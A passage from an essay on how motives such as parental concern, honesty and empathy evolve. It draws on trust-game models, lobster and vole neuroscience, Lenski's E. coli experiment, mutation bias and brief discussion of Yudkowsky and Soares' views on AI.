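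The ability to judge others can evolve as well. In *Co-evolution of Preferences and Information in Simple Games of Trust* (Güth, Kliemt and Peleg, 2000), some trusters know their partner's type perfectly but get a lower payoff in exchange, and the rest know nothing about their partner's type. With the payoffs above and a deduction of 0.1 per turn as truster, the ability is worth having only when between 10% and 90% of people are honest. As long as most people are honest, honesty yields a higher payoff than betrayal only if more than half of trusters have the ability. The population therefore cycles. When there are many good judges, honesty rises above 90%, and the ability no longer makes up for the deduction. Good judges then become rarer, betrayers spread, and the ability becomes worth having again.

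Güth and colleagues represent guilt as a number of points that a betrayer loses. Any loss greater than 1 keeps a partner honest, since it reduces the 3 points for betrayal to less than the 2 for honouring trust. They treat all such losses as a single type because they lead to the same behaviour. Someone who would lose 1.5 points and someone who would lose 15 get the same trust and have the same fitness. So would someone who honoured trust out of affection or religious duty, provided that trusters recognised those motives equally well. In this game, then, perception helps selection distinguish between honest partners and betrayers, but not between the motives that make people honest.

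### Visible and invisible preferences

Güth and his fellow economist Menahem Yaari pioneered this way of modelling preferences, the indirect evolutionary approach, in 1992. Players choose whatever they prefer, but how many descendants they leave depends on their material payoffs, whether or not they care about them. Güth and Kliemt compare this to competition between firms. The engineers who ran some German and Japanese companies put quality first, even when this looked foolish in the short run. Their companies did well because the policy was profitable in the long run, which didn't require anyone to want profit.

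The results depend heavily on whether players can observe each other's preferences. In *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences* (2001), Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo studied the case where they can't. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya compared several degrees of visibility in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007).

| Model | Can players observe preferences? | What evolves |
|---|---|---|
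| Güth and Yaari | Yes | A taste for returning kindness can survive |
| Ok and Vega-Redondo | No | Self-interest is stable in a wide range of environments |
| Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya | Yes | Any stable outcome is efficient, so no other would give players more fitness on average |
| Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya | No | Any stable outcome is a Nash equilibrium, so no player could gain by acting differently alone |

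If others can see what I want, a change in my preferences can change how they act towards me. Otherwise they treat me as they treat everyone else, and I do best by choosing whatever benefits me most materially. Alger and Weibull (2018) survey this literature in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation* and conclude that evolution favours material self-interest only when preferences are private and the population is large and well mixed, so that people with a rare new preference almost never meet each other.

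Even then, the result for hidden preferences in the last row of the table concerns only what people do. Someone may take the most profitable option out of greed or rivalry, or because it is the custom, and those motives would be equally fit.

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya also found that even a small chance of recognizing other players' preferences can destabilize an inefficient outcome. For example, everyone in a population might hunt hares alone, although two people hunting a stag together would each get more. Someone who hunts a stag alone gets nothing. Mutants who hunt stags only when they are certain that they have met another mutant do better than everyone else, however rarely they can be certain. Pardo (2017), in *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”*, showed that this result fails when the signal of the other player's preferences is almost uninformative, however often players receive it,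 because a mutant with only a faint hint about a stranger's preferences would be unwise to hunt a stag.

When others can perceive motives, selection can favor spite as well as altruism. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, showed that in almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's real payoffs, some degree of distortion helps the player because of how opponents respond. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* describes earlier models in which altruism is stable when one player's effort helps the other, and spite is stable when it harms the other. For example, if two people fish in the same small lake and one is known to enjoy the other's losses enough to overfish to cause them, the other may do best to fish less.

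### Cooperating without looking

In the trust game, honest partners and betrayers behave differently. In *Cooperate without looking*, Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015) instead modelled two people who both always cooperate, but only one of whom checks the cost first. In their example, we like a colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper better than one who first asks how many pages it has.

In the envelope game, two players, here called Anna and Ben, meet repeatedly. In each round, Anna gets an envelope containing the size of her temptation to cheat. She chooses whether to open it, then cooperates or cheats. Ben sees whether she looked and what she did, then decides whether to continue.

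Suppose Anna gets 1 point whenever she cooperates. Cheating brings her 2 points in 90% of rounds and 20 points in the other 10%. If Ben continues, there is a 90% chance of another round, so a partnership that neither ends is worth 10 points to her on average. Ben gets 1 point when she cooperates and loses 12 when she cheats.

If Anna looks and sees 20 points, she will take them, because staying honest is worth only 10. Ben loses an average of 0.3 points per round with a partner who cheats one time in ten, so he is better off leaving anyone who looks. Once Anna knows this, she does better not to look. If she is going to lose Ben anyway, she should cheat, but that brings an average of only 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.8 points, compared with the 10 she can get by leaving the envelope closed.

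More generally, let a be Anna's payoff from cooperating, w the chance of another round, p the probability of a low temptation, and c_low and c_high what she gets by cheating. Cooperation without looking can last if

a / (1 − w) ≥ p × c_low + (1 − p) × c_high

whereas cooperation with looking requires

a / (1 − w) ≥ c_high

Someone who doesn't look has to resist only the average temptation, but someone who looks has to resist the largest one.

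Hoffman and colleagues also simulated populations in which successful strategies spread. They tried 50 values of a, with 10,000 random starting mixtures, and recorded each population's behavior after 1,000 generations. In some populations, everyone cheated and partners left, which is always an equilibrium. In others, people cooperated without looking. In a third group, partners left only those who cheated, and cooperators who looked coexisted with cooperators who didn't. This can happen when even the high temptation is too small to be worth taking, for example 8 points in Anna's case. Both kinds of cooperator then act the same way and are treated the same way, so selection favors neither.

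The researchers conclude that authentic altruism is possible, because people who think only of the benefit to others are trusted more, and that trust can be worth the occasional large sacrifice. The model supports the somewhat weaker claim that people can benefit from cooperating without checking how large the sacrifice would be. Someone who cooperates out of habit or follows a strict rule doesn't check either.

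### Mimics

All of this could fail if betrayers can copy the signs of honesty. In the trust game, a perfect mimic gets 3 each time and an honest partner gets 2. Mimics would spread until fewer than half of honest-looking people were honest, and trusters would then start ignoring the signs.

According to Collins, Frank replies that emotions are hard to fake, and that people would have stopped relying on them if they weren't. Collins is not fully convinced, because the disadvantages of faking seem small and many psychopaths manage to appear trustworthy. Perhaps cheats stay rare because people find them out and tell others, but then reputation matters more than the emotional signal.

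If trusters catch some mimics, faking honesty doesn't have to reduce a mimic's payoff by much for honesty to do better. A mimic who loses f by faking honesty, and whom trusters still refuse with probability q, averages 3 − 2q − f. If trusters catch 30% of mimics, honesty does better when f is greater than 0.4. If they catch none, f has to be greater than 1.

A slow start to a relationship can also deter cheats. *Building trust by wasting time* (Bergstrom et al., 2008) argues that long courtships and contract negotiations can make lasting cooperation stable by changing the incentives, in addition to anything they reveal about a partner. Suppose a loyal player gets 2 points per round and stays with each partner for ten rounds, while a cheat gets 3 points per round by betraying a new partner each time. If a player loses 2 points whenever they start a relationship, the cheat averages 1 point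 per round and the loyal player 1.8. But this works even if nobody can perceive anyone's motives, and a completely selfish person would have the same reason to be loyal.

*Emotions as strategic signals (2004)* also limits Frank's claim. It argues that emotions can commit people in assurance games, where each player does best by cooperating if the other does, but not in prisoner's dilemmas, where each does best by cheating no matter what the other does. In an assurance game, a player who has convinced the other of their good intentions gains nothing by cheating. On this view, the restaurant partners would be safe only if guilt, or something else, had already made cheating unattractive to both.

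### Why real friends might be easier to build

Mimics may also be rare because they are harder for evolution to produce. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest this in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online material for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book about the dangers of advanced AI. Looking like a good friend helped our ancestors survive, and Yudkowsky and Soares conjecture that genes for real friendship are "a simple hack for making organisms that look like good friends".

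Yudkowsky and Soares's reason is that natural selection has to describe an entire brain in a small genome. Human DNA has about 3 billion bases, or around 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. A complete guide to when one can safely betray a friend would take up a lot of that space. They apply the same argument to honesty, and add that our ancestors had to look honest in many situations before they were clever enough to work out when a lie was safe, so some of them came to care about honesty itself. They expect a different result from gradient descent, the method that adjusts an AI model's parameters during training. It sets each parameter directly, so it has much less need for simple solutions.

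They offer this as a guess, and point out that most animals differ from humans in this respect. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* gives the general idea some theoretical support. It argues that caring about others' payoffs can be stable when complicated strategies carry a penalty and the same agents play many different games.

However, genes wouldn't need to contain a guide to betrayal, because people can learn when betrayal is safe. Genes could produce just a simple desire, and a desire to be liked seems about as simple as a desire for one's friends to do well. Someone who wants to be liked will learn from experience to act like a good friend, at least while friends are watching. The conjecture explains why evolution might not have made people expert deceivers from birth, but it doesn't rule out that people evolved a desire to be liked instead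 of a desire for their friends to do well.

### How well people read one another

There is better evidence that people respond to signs of motive than that they read motives accurately. Hoffman and colleagues cite findings that deliberation slows people down, widens their pupils, raises their heart rate and sometimes makes them blush or stammer, which gives others signs to notice. In one experiment, participants who read about someone returning a lost wallet thought better of a person who did so without hesitating than of one who hesitated. In another, participants cooperated more with players who had earlier helped a third person while believing that nobody could repay them.

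The psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo (2006) pooled the results of experiments in which people tried to tell lies from truths without special equipment. The judges were right 54% of the time, recognising 47% of the lies and believing 61% of the true statements. If players in the trust game judged each other this accurately, betrayers would do better than honest partners, averaging 2.06 against 1.61. Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan got a more encouraging result in 1993. Their subjects talked to each other for half an hour before playing a prisoner's dilemma, and predicted each other's choices substantially better than chance.

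Our ancestors mostly dealt with people they had known for years, whom they could presumably judge better than participants in a laboratory can judge a stranger. But much of what we know about our friends comes from what they have done, and people whose different motives have always led to the same conduct will earn the same reputation. To tell the motives apart, an observer needs another sign, such as a blush, an odd question or, for developers inspecting an AI model, something in its internal workings.

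When two motives lead to the same conduct, though, selection may favour one of them even if others judge motives poorly, because neither motive starts with the betrayer's advantage. Suppose that neighbours help parents they think are concerned, that this help raises a parent's fitness by 1%, and that they think 55% of concerned parents and 45% of distressed ones are concerned. Concern then has a fitness advantage of 0.1%, 20 times the threshold for effective selection in a population with an effective size of 10,000. Nobody knows whether our ancestors could distinguish these two motives even that well.

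## How history and inherited mechanisms settle which motive evolves

If two motives lead to the same care, place about the same demands on the carer, and can barely be told apart by other people, selection has little effect on which one spreads, and genetic drift may determine the result. But motives evolved in animals that already had particular kinds of brains and hormones, and a change that was easy and useful in one lineage may have been impossible or useless in another. So the outcome may have depended largely on what the animals had already inherited when a new motive first appeared.

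History and inherited mechanisms can settle which motive evolves only if evolution can produce the same behaviour in different ways. There is good evidence that it can, but most of it concerns nerve cells, genes and hormones, and we can infer little from it about what animals want.

### One behaviour, several mechanisms

A small group of nerve cells makes part of a lobster's stomach contract rhythmically. Three kinds of cell fire one after another, and the cycle repeats about every 1.5 seconds. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) wanted to know how precisely the parts of such a circuit must match for it to work. They built a simplified computer model with three cells and seven connections. They used five or six versions of each cell and gave each connection one of five or six strengths, from zero to strong enough to overwhelm the receiving cell. With 150 combinations of cells and 135,000 combinations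 of connections, there were 20,250,000 possible circuits.

They simulated all these circuits and compared the results with recordings from 99 real lobsters on 15 features of the rhythm, such as the length of each burst of firing. In 452,516 circuits (2.2%), all 15 features fell within the normal range for real lobsters. These circuits differed greatly. They included all 150 combinations of cells, and six of the seven connections took every strength from zero to the maximum. The seventh nearly always had to be weak, as it is in real lobsters.

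In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich question whether a database of models is the right tool for measuring how much real circuits vary. A model may work with settings that no lobster has. But experimenters measured the same nerve cell in different animals and found severalfold differences in how easily currents pass through its membrane, so at least some of the variation is real.

Circuits that produce the same rhythm can also respond differently to a disturbance. Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025), in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, produced 100 versions of the model with similar rhythms, then changed their settings at random by increasing amounts. The normal rhythm survived more often in some versions than in others. Similarly, the parents at the fire act alike until somebody offers them a pill. If lobsters often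 meet such disturbances, selection can remove the more fragile circuits, so the number that are equally good in practice may be well below 452,516.

In the monogamous oldfield mouse, fathers build nests, lick their pups and huddle over them as much as mothers do. Fathers do much less in a close relative, the promiscuous deer mouse. For *The genetic basis of parental care evolution in monogamous mice*, Bendesky, Kwon and colleagues (2017) swapped newborn pups between the two species. With minor exceptions, the pups grew up to care for their young the way their own species does, not the way their foster parents' species does, so the difference is mostly inherited.

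The researchers then crossed the species and measured how 769 of the original pairs' grandchildren looked after their pups. Twelve regions of the genome affected parental care, and eight of them had different effects in males and females. Bendesky and colleagues conclude that monogamous males and females reach similar levels of care by "different genetic routes". Different genes could still act on the same brain circuit. For example, a gene that acts only in males might switch on a circuit that pregnancy switches on in females.

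One of the 12 regions affected nest building but no other kind of care. It contains the gene for the hormone vasopressin, and this gene is 2.8 times as active in the brains of deer mice, the poorer nest builders. When the researchers injected vasopressin into the brains of oldfield mice, the mice built worse nests but licked, huddled over and retrieved their pups as before. Nest building therefore seems to have its own control. If all parental care came from a single desire for the pups' welfare, weakening that desire should have reduced every kind of care. Other regions had broader effects, including one that affected how much fathers huddled, licked and retrieved, so the mice may have both general and specific controls.

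The neuroscientist Geert De Vries argued in 2004 that some differences between male and female brains make the behaviour of the two sexes more alike. His best-known example is the prairie vole, a small rodent in which both parents look after the young. Pregnancy and birth expose a mother to hormones that prepare her for this, but a father does not get this exposure. He has many more vasopressin fibres than she does in a brain region called the septum, and injections of vasopressin there make males spend more time with pups. De Vries suggested that the fibres do for fathers some of what pregnancy does for mothers. *Neuroendocrine-Immune Crosstalk Shapes Sex-Specific Brain Development* calls such a case a compensatory sex difference, in which different underlying processes produce the same behaviour in males and females.

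Prairie voles also form lasting pairs, and many experiments suggested that they need the hormone oxytocin to do so. Oxytocin makes voles bond with a partner they have just met, and drugs that block its receptor, the protein through which cells respond to it, prevent bonding. In *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used gene editing to breed three lines of voles with no working receptor. Each vole lived with an unaltered partner for a week and could then choose between the partner and a stranger. The 56 males and 50 females without the receptor spent more time with their partners than with the strangers, as ordinary voles do.

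Voles without the receptor also spent a normal amount of time with their pups, but the mothers had more trouble nursing. Fewer of their pups survived to weaning, and the survivors weighed less, perhaps because the mothers released less milk.

Berendzen and colleagues suggest several reasons why their results differ from the earlier ones. Voles that lack the receptor from conception may develop other pathways to make up for it. The drugs may have blocked something else. Oxytocin can also act through one of the receptors for vasopressin. The mutation was made in a laboratory and did not evolve, but it shows that more than one mechanism can produce a bond.

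None of these studies establishes a difference in motive. A lobster's stomach rhythm presumably involves no motive, and two parents can both be concerned for their children even if the connections in their brains have different strengths. If motives depend on the brain, they can differ only if the brain's mechanisms do, but different mechanisms can also produce the same motive. So the studies show only that different motives could have evolved behind the same behaviour.

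To find out what an animal wants, an experimenter has to change what its behaviour can achieve or what the animal feels. Rats often learn to open a small tube in which another rat is trapped. In 2016, Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues gave rats midazolam, a drug that reduces anxiety. The drugged rats did not free the trapped rat, but they did open a tube containing chocolate, so the drug hadn't made them too drowsy or clumsy to do it. This suggests that the rats' helping depended on their own distress. But a rat that was concerned for its companion might also have to feel distress before it acted, so the experiment doesn't show that the rats helped in order to end their own distress.

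### Twelve flasks of bacteria

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Wonderful Life* (1989) that the history of life would turn out differently if we could rewind it and run it again. Nobody can do this with animals, but biologists have done it with bacteria. In 1988, Richard Lenski put identical *E. coli* into twelve flasks, and researchers have kept the populations growing ever since. The bacteria live on a small amount of glucose. The flasks also contain plenty of citrate, but *E. coli* can't normally live on citrate when oxygen is present. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population of Escherichia coli*, calls this inability a defining trait of the species.

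Around generation 31,000, a few bacteria in one flask could grow very slowly on citrate. National Geographic's *The Birth of the New, The Rewiring of the Old* describes how their descendants improved over the next couple of thousand generations, took over the flask and turned it cloudy. None of the other eleven populations has done the same.

Growth on citrate might have required a single, extremely rare mutation that could have happened in any flask at any time, or earlier mutations in this flask might have made it possible. Lenski's laboratory had frozen samples of each population over time, so Zachary Blount, then a graduate student there, could thaw bacteria from different points in the flask's history and let them evolve again. He did this in three experiments, and 17 of 3,212 cultures evolved growth on citrate. National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations*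 reports that the ability evolved much more often in bacteria from later generations. Blount and his colleagues also tested 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor and 9 trillion more from the first 15,000 generations, and found no citrate users among them.

These results are an example of path dependence. They are hard to explain by one rare mutation, because it should have been equally likely in early and late samples.

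The researchers later found the mutation that first allowed growth on citrate. *E. coli* has a gene for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but the gene is normally active only without oxygen. The mutation put a copy of this gene next to a genetic switch that is on when oxygen is present. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018, *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*) inserted this mutation into bacteria from various points in the first 31,500 generations. It would have been slightly useful even to the original ancestor. But early on, bacteria with mutations that improved growth on glucose had a larger advantage and outcompeted any that could use citrate. Some of these improvements then made the citrate mutation harmful. Further mutations made it useful again, and by then adaptation to glucose had slowed, so bacteria that could use citrate faced less competition.

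Some biologists dispute that growth on citrate is so hard to evolve. In 2016, Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich grew *E. coli* with citrate and very little other food, and obtained 46 independent mutants that could use citrate, some within 12 generations. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, argue that Lenski's experiment misleads about how unlikely the change is. The two sets of results are compatible. Even weak growth on citrate is a great advantage when a bacterium has almost nothing else to eat, so history matters little. The first citrate users in Lenski's flasks gained much less, because fresh glucose arrived every day. History has more influence when the options are close in fitness, as the rival motives for parental care may be.

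Lactose is a better parallel for equally fit motives than citrate, because the alternative routes turned out to be about equally good. Bacteria normally make the proteins for digesting lactose only when they detect it, because another protein, the repressor, otherwise keeps the genes switched off. When lactose is always available, mutations that disable the repressor are useful and common. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* (2021) studied 24 populations that had evolved for 8,000 generations in environments containing lactose. Eight had no detectable mutations of this kind. When the researchers introduced such mutations into these eight, they were useless or harmful, although they had been useful to the ancestor. Yet the eight populations were as fit as the others, because earlier mutations had already given them the same benefit.

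The same could happen with motives. In the earlier example of a parent with two independent motives, the second raised the chance of acting by only 8.55 percentage points, because it helped only when the first failed. In a population where parents have neither motive, the first one to appear raises that chance by 85.5 points. If one child in 1,000 meets a danger that only its parent can avert, the first motive to appear raises fitness by about 0.086% and the second by about 0.0086%.

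If each motive also has a drawback that lowers fitness by 0.005%, this makes little difference to the motive that evolves first but leaves the second with an advantage of less than 0.004%. That is too small for selection to act on effectively in a population with an effective size of 10,000. Whichever motive evolved first, concern or distress, would therefore tend to make the other unnecessary.

Replacing the first motive would be even harder. A lineage whose parents act out of distress can't safely lose the distress until something else makes them act, so it would have to acquire concern first, while concern was nearly redundant. Boudry and Vlerick argued similarly that a lineage that relies on beliefs can't easily do without them. Parents today may therefore have a particular motive mainly because their distant ancestors happened to have it, even if a parent designed from scratch could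 do just as well with another.

### Building with inherited parts

Earlier steps also affect which changes are possible. In 1985, John Maynard Smith and eight colleagues defined a developmental constraint as a bias in the variants that organisms produce, or a limit on how far they can vary, caused by how development works. When frogs evolve fewer toes, they usually lose the first one, whereas salamanders usually lose the fifth. Pere Alberch, one of the eight colleagues, and Emily Gale had treated the growing limbs of both with a drug that interferes with cell division, and the animals grew fewer toes. The frogs tended to lack the first toe and the salamanders the fifth, as in evolution. In each case, the missing toe is the last to form. Selection may have favoured fewer toes in both groups, but the order in which toes grow helped determine which one disappeared.

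Nobody has a comparable account of how desires develop, so nobody can say which motives a mammal's brain could easily have produced. But evolution often reuses existing parts, as it did with the citrate gene. This suggests where a new motive might come from, though not how often each kind of variant arises.

The neuroscientists Michael Numan and Larry Young proposed in 2016 that the bond between mates drew on the mechanisms behind the bond between mother and infant. All mammal mothers nurse their young, but fewer than one in ten mammal species live in pairs, so maternal care probably came first. In both kinds of bond, oxytocin and dopamine, a chemical involved in learning about rewards, act on a brain region called the nucleus accumbens, where they seem to help make one particular individual attractive. A mutation that made this system respond to a mate as well as to a pup might have been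 enough to start a pair bond.

The proposal is plausible, but a shared hormone is weak evidence for a shared motive. *A fine line between attack and care* (Rigney, 2024) discusses experiments on mandarin voles that have never mated. Some of these voles care for pups and others attack them, and oxytocin neurons that project from one brain region to another affect both behaviours. In other experiments, voles formed pair bonds without an oxytocin receptor, which suggests that the bond depends on the receptor less than researchers had thought. A better test would be whether mothers and mates respond alike when an experimenter changes what their care achieves or how they feel.

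If the proposal is right, the motive behind maternal care may have strongly influenced later relationships. If early mammal mothers protected their young out of something like concern, mates who bonded through the same mechanisms would probably have felt concern for each other too, whether or not concern was the best motive for keeping a pair together. Mates might instead have inherited a motive to relieve their own distress if that was mainly why mothers protected their young. So Sober and Wilson's assumption that altruism and hedonism were equally available may be true of parental care but false of relationships that evolved later.

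### Did empathy begin as a way to predict others?

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest another case of reuse in *Human Values Are Contingent*, also part of their book's online material. They propose that our ancestors needed to know which companions were friends and which were about to betray them. Brains are hard to predict, but each ancestor could use its own similar brain as a template, pretending to have someone else's knowledge and preferences and noticing what thoughts followed. The pretending wasn't completely separate from the ancestor's own feelings, so imagining another's pain hurt a little. This would explain why we wince when someone drops a rock on their toe. Yudkowsky and Soares add that natural selection may later have used the same machinery to let individuals think about themselves.

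They describe this as a guess. The real story, they write, is probably more complicated and may have begun long before there were primates.

Some evidence supports the idea that we use our own pain system to understand other people's pain. In 2015, Markus Rütgen and colleagues gave volunteers a fake painkiller. It made electric shocks hurt less and also reduced the volunteers' empathy for another person getting shocks. In a second experiment, a drug that blocks the body's natural painkillers cancelled both effects.

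However, people don't need their own pain to recognise someone else's. In 2006, Nicolas Danziger and colleagues tested 12 patients born unable to feel pain. The patients judged pain from facial expressions about as well as other people did, but underestimated it when they watched videos of injuries in which they couldn't see or hear the victim's reaction. A person's own experience of pain seems to make it easier to recognise pain in others, as Yudkowsky and Soares suppose, but people can learn to do much of this without it.

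The evidence from rodents fits the conjecture less well. Mice in pain writhe more when a cage-mate next to them is also in pain. Prairie voles groom a partner that has just had a stressful experience, and their own stress hormones rise to match the partner's. If these responses have the same origin as human empathy, empathy didn't begin with primates trying to detect betrayal. The primatologist Frans de Waal and the psychologist Daniel Batson have both traced human sympathy to parental care instead. A mammal mother who ignored her infant's distress would have lost the infant, long before any of her descendants had to keep track of allies. If the response to infants' distress extended to the distress of other individuals, it could have produced much of what Yudkowsky and Soares want to explain.

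Their account also doesn't explain how feeling another's pain leads to caring about it. Someone who winces at the sight of an injured toe has a reason to stop feeling the pain, but they can do that by looking away. The leak that Yudkowsky and Soares describe would therefore most directly produce the distressed parent's motive. The concerned parent's motive requires a further step, in which the other person's welfare comes to matter for its own sake. Being able to predict others isn't enough, since a torturer may also know exactly how much something hurts.

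Yudkowsky and Soares call empathy a glorious accident. They may be right about how it began, but once it affected whom people helped, it also affected fitness. If wincing at others' pain had lowered fitness by much more than 0.005%, selection could have reduced it over the millions of generations since primates first lived in groups. Empathy also seems to have useful limits. In a 2006 experiment by Tania Singer and colleagues, men's brains responded less to the pain of someone who had just treated them unfairly in a game. The men may have learned to respond this way, but even then their empathy was not simply a side effect that they couldn't control.

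Yudkowsky and Soares use the conjecture to argue that AI systems won't acquire empathy the way humans did. An AI has no toes and doesn't start with a humanlike brain to use as a template for predicting people. This part of their argument doesn't depend on the details of the conjecture, because an AI system has no history of parental care either.

### When unrelated lineages arrive at the same solution

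The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris thinks evolution is far more predictable than Gould believed. In *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable* (2010), he collects cases of convergence, in which separate lineages evolved the same solution. Bacteria and archaea, two very old groups of single-celled organisms, both swim by rotating a filament, but the motor that turns it evolved separately in each. Species in both groups also adapted independently to extreme heat or to very salty water.

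Even though convergence is this common, intelligent animals with helpless young may not all evolve to love them for their own sake, because different mechanisms can meet the same need. The two swimming motors, for example, do the same job with different parts. The bacterial motor runs on charged particles that flow into the cell. The archaeal motor runs on ATP, the cell's ordinary fuel, and is related to the machinery for a different kind of filament, which many bacteria use to grip surfaces. A physicist could have predicted that small swimmers would benefit from a rotating filament, but not which parts each group would use to build it.

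Experiments with microbes also show a mixture of convergence and dependence on history. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* (2024) found that separate populations of starving bacteria adapted in very similar ways, though whether a mutation was useful often depended on which others the bacteria already had. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* (2013) found that the past of a population of viruses affected its genes but not the traits measured. In general, we should expect the most convergence in whatever affects fitness, and the least in whatever can vary without affecting it. A difference in motive is of the second kind as long as it doesn't affect behaviour, reputation or the resources used.

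Monogamy has also evolved many times. In deer mice and their relatives alone, it evolved at least twice, along with care by both parents, and did so under different ecological conditions (Khadraoui, Merritt and colleagues, 2022, *Post-mating parental behavior trajectories differ across four species of deer mice*). Here the mechanisms seem to have converged as well as the behaviour. Berendzen and colleagues point out that oxytocin, vasopressin and related molecules have repeatedly been involved as complex social systems, including monogamy, evolved. In 2019, Rebecca Young and colleagues compared the brains of monogamous and non-monogamous mice, voles, birds, frogs and fish, and found 24 genes whose activity tended to differ in the same direction.

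This is the best reason to think that related motives might evolve repeatedly. However, these animals are all vertebrates that inherited versions of the same hormones and many of the same brain regions from a common ancestor. Their similarity may come as much from that ancestry as from the advantages of the solution. An intelligent species that evolved from something like an octopus, or on another planet, would be a stronger test. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who were good at mathematics before they began to live in large groups. Such aliens might have evolved precise instincts about who shared 50% of their genes and who shared 12.5%, and formed all other alliances by explicit agreement, without any general feeling of kindness.

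Yudkowsky and Soares also think that human moral ideas depended on the course of history. In their view, the Christian belief that God made all people played an important part in ending slavery, and they doubt that slavery would have ended without such beliefs. But earlier movements had also taught universal concern. The followers of Mozi in China argued for impartial care for everyone about four centuries before Christ, and Buddhists in India taught compassion for all living things. Neither movement led to the end of slavery. Culture may therefore show the same pattern as biology, with similar ideas arising in different places and their consequences depending on local history.

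In 2020, Désirée Brucks and Auguste von Bayern reported that African grey parrots pass tokens to a neighbour who can exchange them for food, even when they get nothing immediate in return. Blue-headed macaws in the same experiment mostly didn't. The last common ancestor of parrots and humans lived more than 300 million years ago and probably didn't help others in this way, so such helping seems to have evolved separately in parrots and humans. The grey parrots may want their neighbour to eat, or they may simply enjoy the exchange, and their behaviour would look the same either way.

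## How often each variant arises, and whether simple ones arise more

If the first useful motive to spread makes its rivals almost redundant, which one evolves depends largely on which arises first. Mutation may produce some motives far more often than others. Suppose parents in an ancient species are indifferent to their young, and a mutation could make them either concerned (variant A) or distressed (variant B). Both variants would raise fitness by the same amount, but mutations that produce A are 100 times as common as those that produce B.

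If each of the 2N copies of a gene in a population of N animals has a probability μ of mutating into a given variant, about 2Nμ new copies of the variant appear in each generation. When the variant has a small advantage s, each new copy has a chance of about 2s of spreading to everyone, such as the 1 in 50 given earlier for an advantage of 1%. So successful copies appear at a rate of about

2Nμ × 2s

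per generation. Say that N is 10,000, the advantage is 1%, and one gene copy in 10 million mutates into A. A new copy of A then appears every 500 generations on average, and a successful one every 25,000. For B, which arises 100 times less often, the average wait is 2.5 million generations.

The chance that A's first successful copy appears before B's is A's share of the combined rate:

μ_A s_A / (μ_A s_A + μ_B s_B)

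With equal advantages, this is 100/101, or about 99%. If B has twice A's advantage, it is 100/102, which is still about 98%.

| How much more often A arises | A comes first if B is equally useful | If B has twice the advantage | If B has ten times the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally often | 50% | 33% | 9% |
| Twice as often | 67% | 50% | 17% |
| 10 times | 91% | 83% | 50% |
| 100 times | 99% | 98% | 91% |

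This calculation assumes that neither variant is present at the start, that one mutation is enough to produce either, that whichever spreads first stays, and that successful mutations are rare. The last assumption holds in the example because A needs at most about 2,000 generations to spread, so it has normally finished long before a successful B appears. The assumption would fail in a population of 10 million with the same mutation rates. A would take roughly 3,000 generations to spread, while a successful B with twice A's advantage would appear about every 1,250 generations, so B would often appear before A had finished spreading and overtake it.

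*Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution* (Cano, Gitschlag and colleagues, 2023) describes simulations of protein evolution at different values of Nμ, the population size multiplied by the mutation rate. When Nμ was about 0.0001, differences in mutation rate had a fully proportional effect on which changes evolved. Most of this effect disappeared as Nμ rose from 0.01 to 1. *Constructive neutral evolution* argues that a bias in mutation matters because new variants appear so rarely, and that it can matter even when every variant spreads by selection. Biologists used to think that such a bias could steer evolution only if mutation rates were high.

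It is hard to say which side of this line a motive would fall on. In humans, a particular DNA letter mutates in roughly one copy in 100 million per generation. If mutations at only ten letters could produce a motive, Nμ would be about 0.001 in a population of 10,000, and the motive that arises more often would have a large advantage. If mutations at 10,000 letters could produce it, Nμ would be about 1. The population would then probably contain both motives already, and the fitter one would usually win.

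Mutation can also affect which of two equally fit motives a population has, if they can replace each other by drift. In a population of N people with a mutation rate of μ, each generation brings 2Nμ new copies, and each has a 1/(2N) chance of spreading to everyone, so replacements happen at a rate of μ whatever the population's size. If mutations turned distress into concern 100 times as often as the reverse, a population would have concern about 99% of the time in the long run. But at a rate of one in 10 million per generation, a single replacement would take about 10 million generations, or 250 million years for humans, so the order in which the motives arose probably mattered more.

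### Experiments with mutation rates

Researchers can test this directly in bacteria by changing how often a mutation occurs without changing what it does. Cano and colleagues describe an experiment by Horton and colleagues on two strains of *Pseudomonas fluorescens* that had lost the ability to swim. One strain adapted through the same change to one DNA letter more than 95% of the time, while the other adapted through mutations in a variety of genes. Horton and colleagues suspected that the surrounding DNA made this letter unusually likely to mutate in the first strain. They altered that DNA without changing the protein, and the strain began to adapt through various genes instead. When they built the same mutation hotspot into the other strain, it came to rely on the single mutation.

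Ordinary differences in mutation rate can matter too. In an experiment by MacLean and colleagues, 284 cultures of a related bacterium evolved resistance to the antibiotic rifampicin through 35 different mutations in one gene. The mutation rates of the 11 they measured varied 30-fold. The advantages of the mutations varied much less, implying that their chances of spreading ranged from 45% to 83%. The two mutations that evolved most often had only average fitness.

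How often each useful mutation arose mattered even in these bacteria, which were under strong selection. It should matter more for equally fit motives, because no difference in fitness can counteract it.

### The arrival of the frequent

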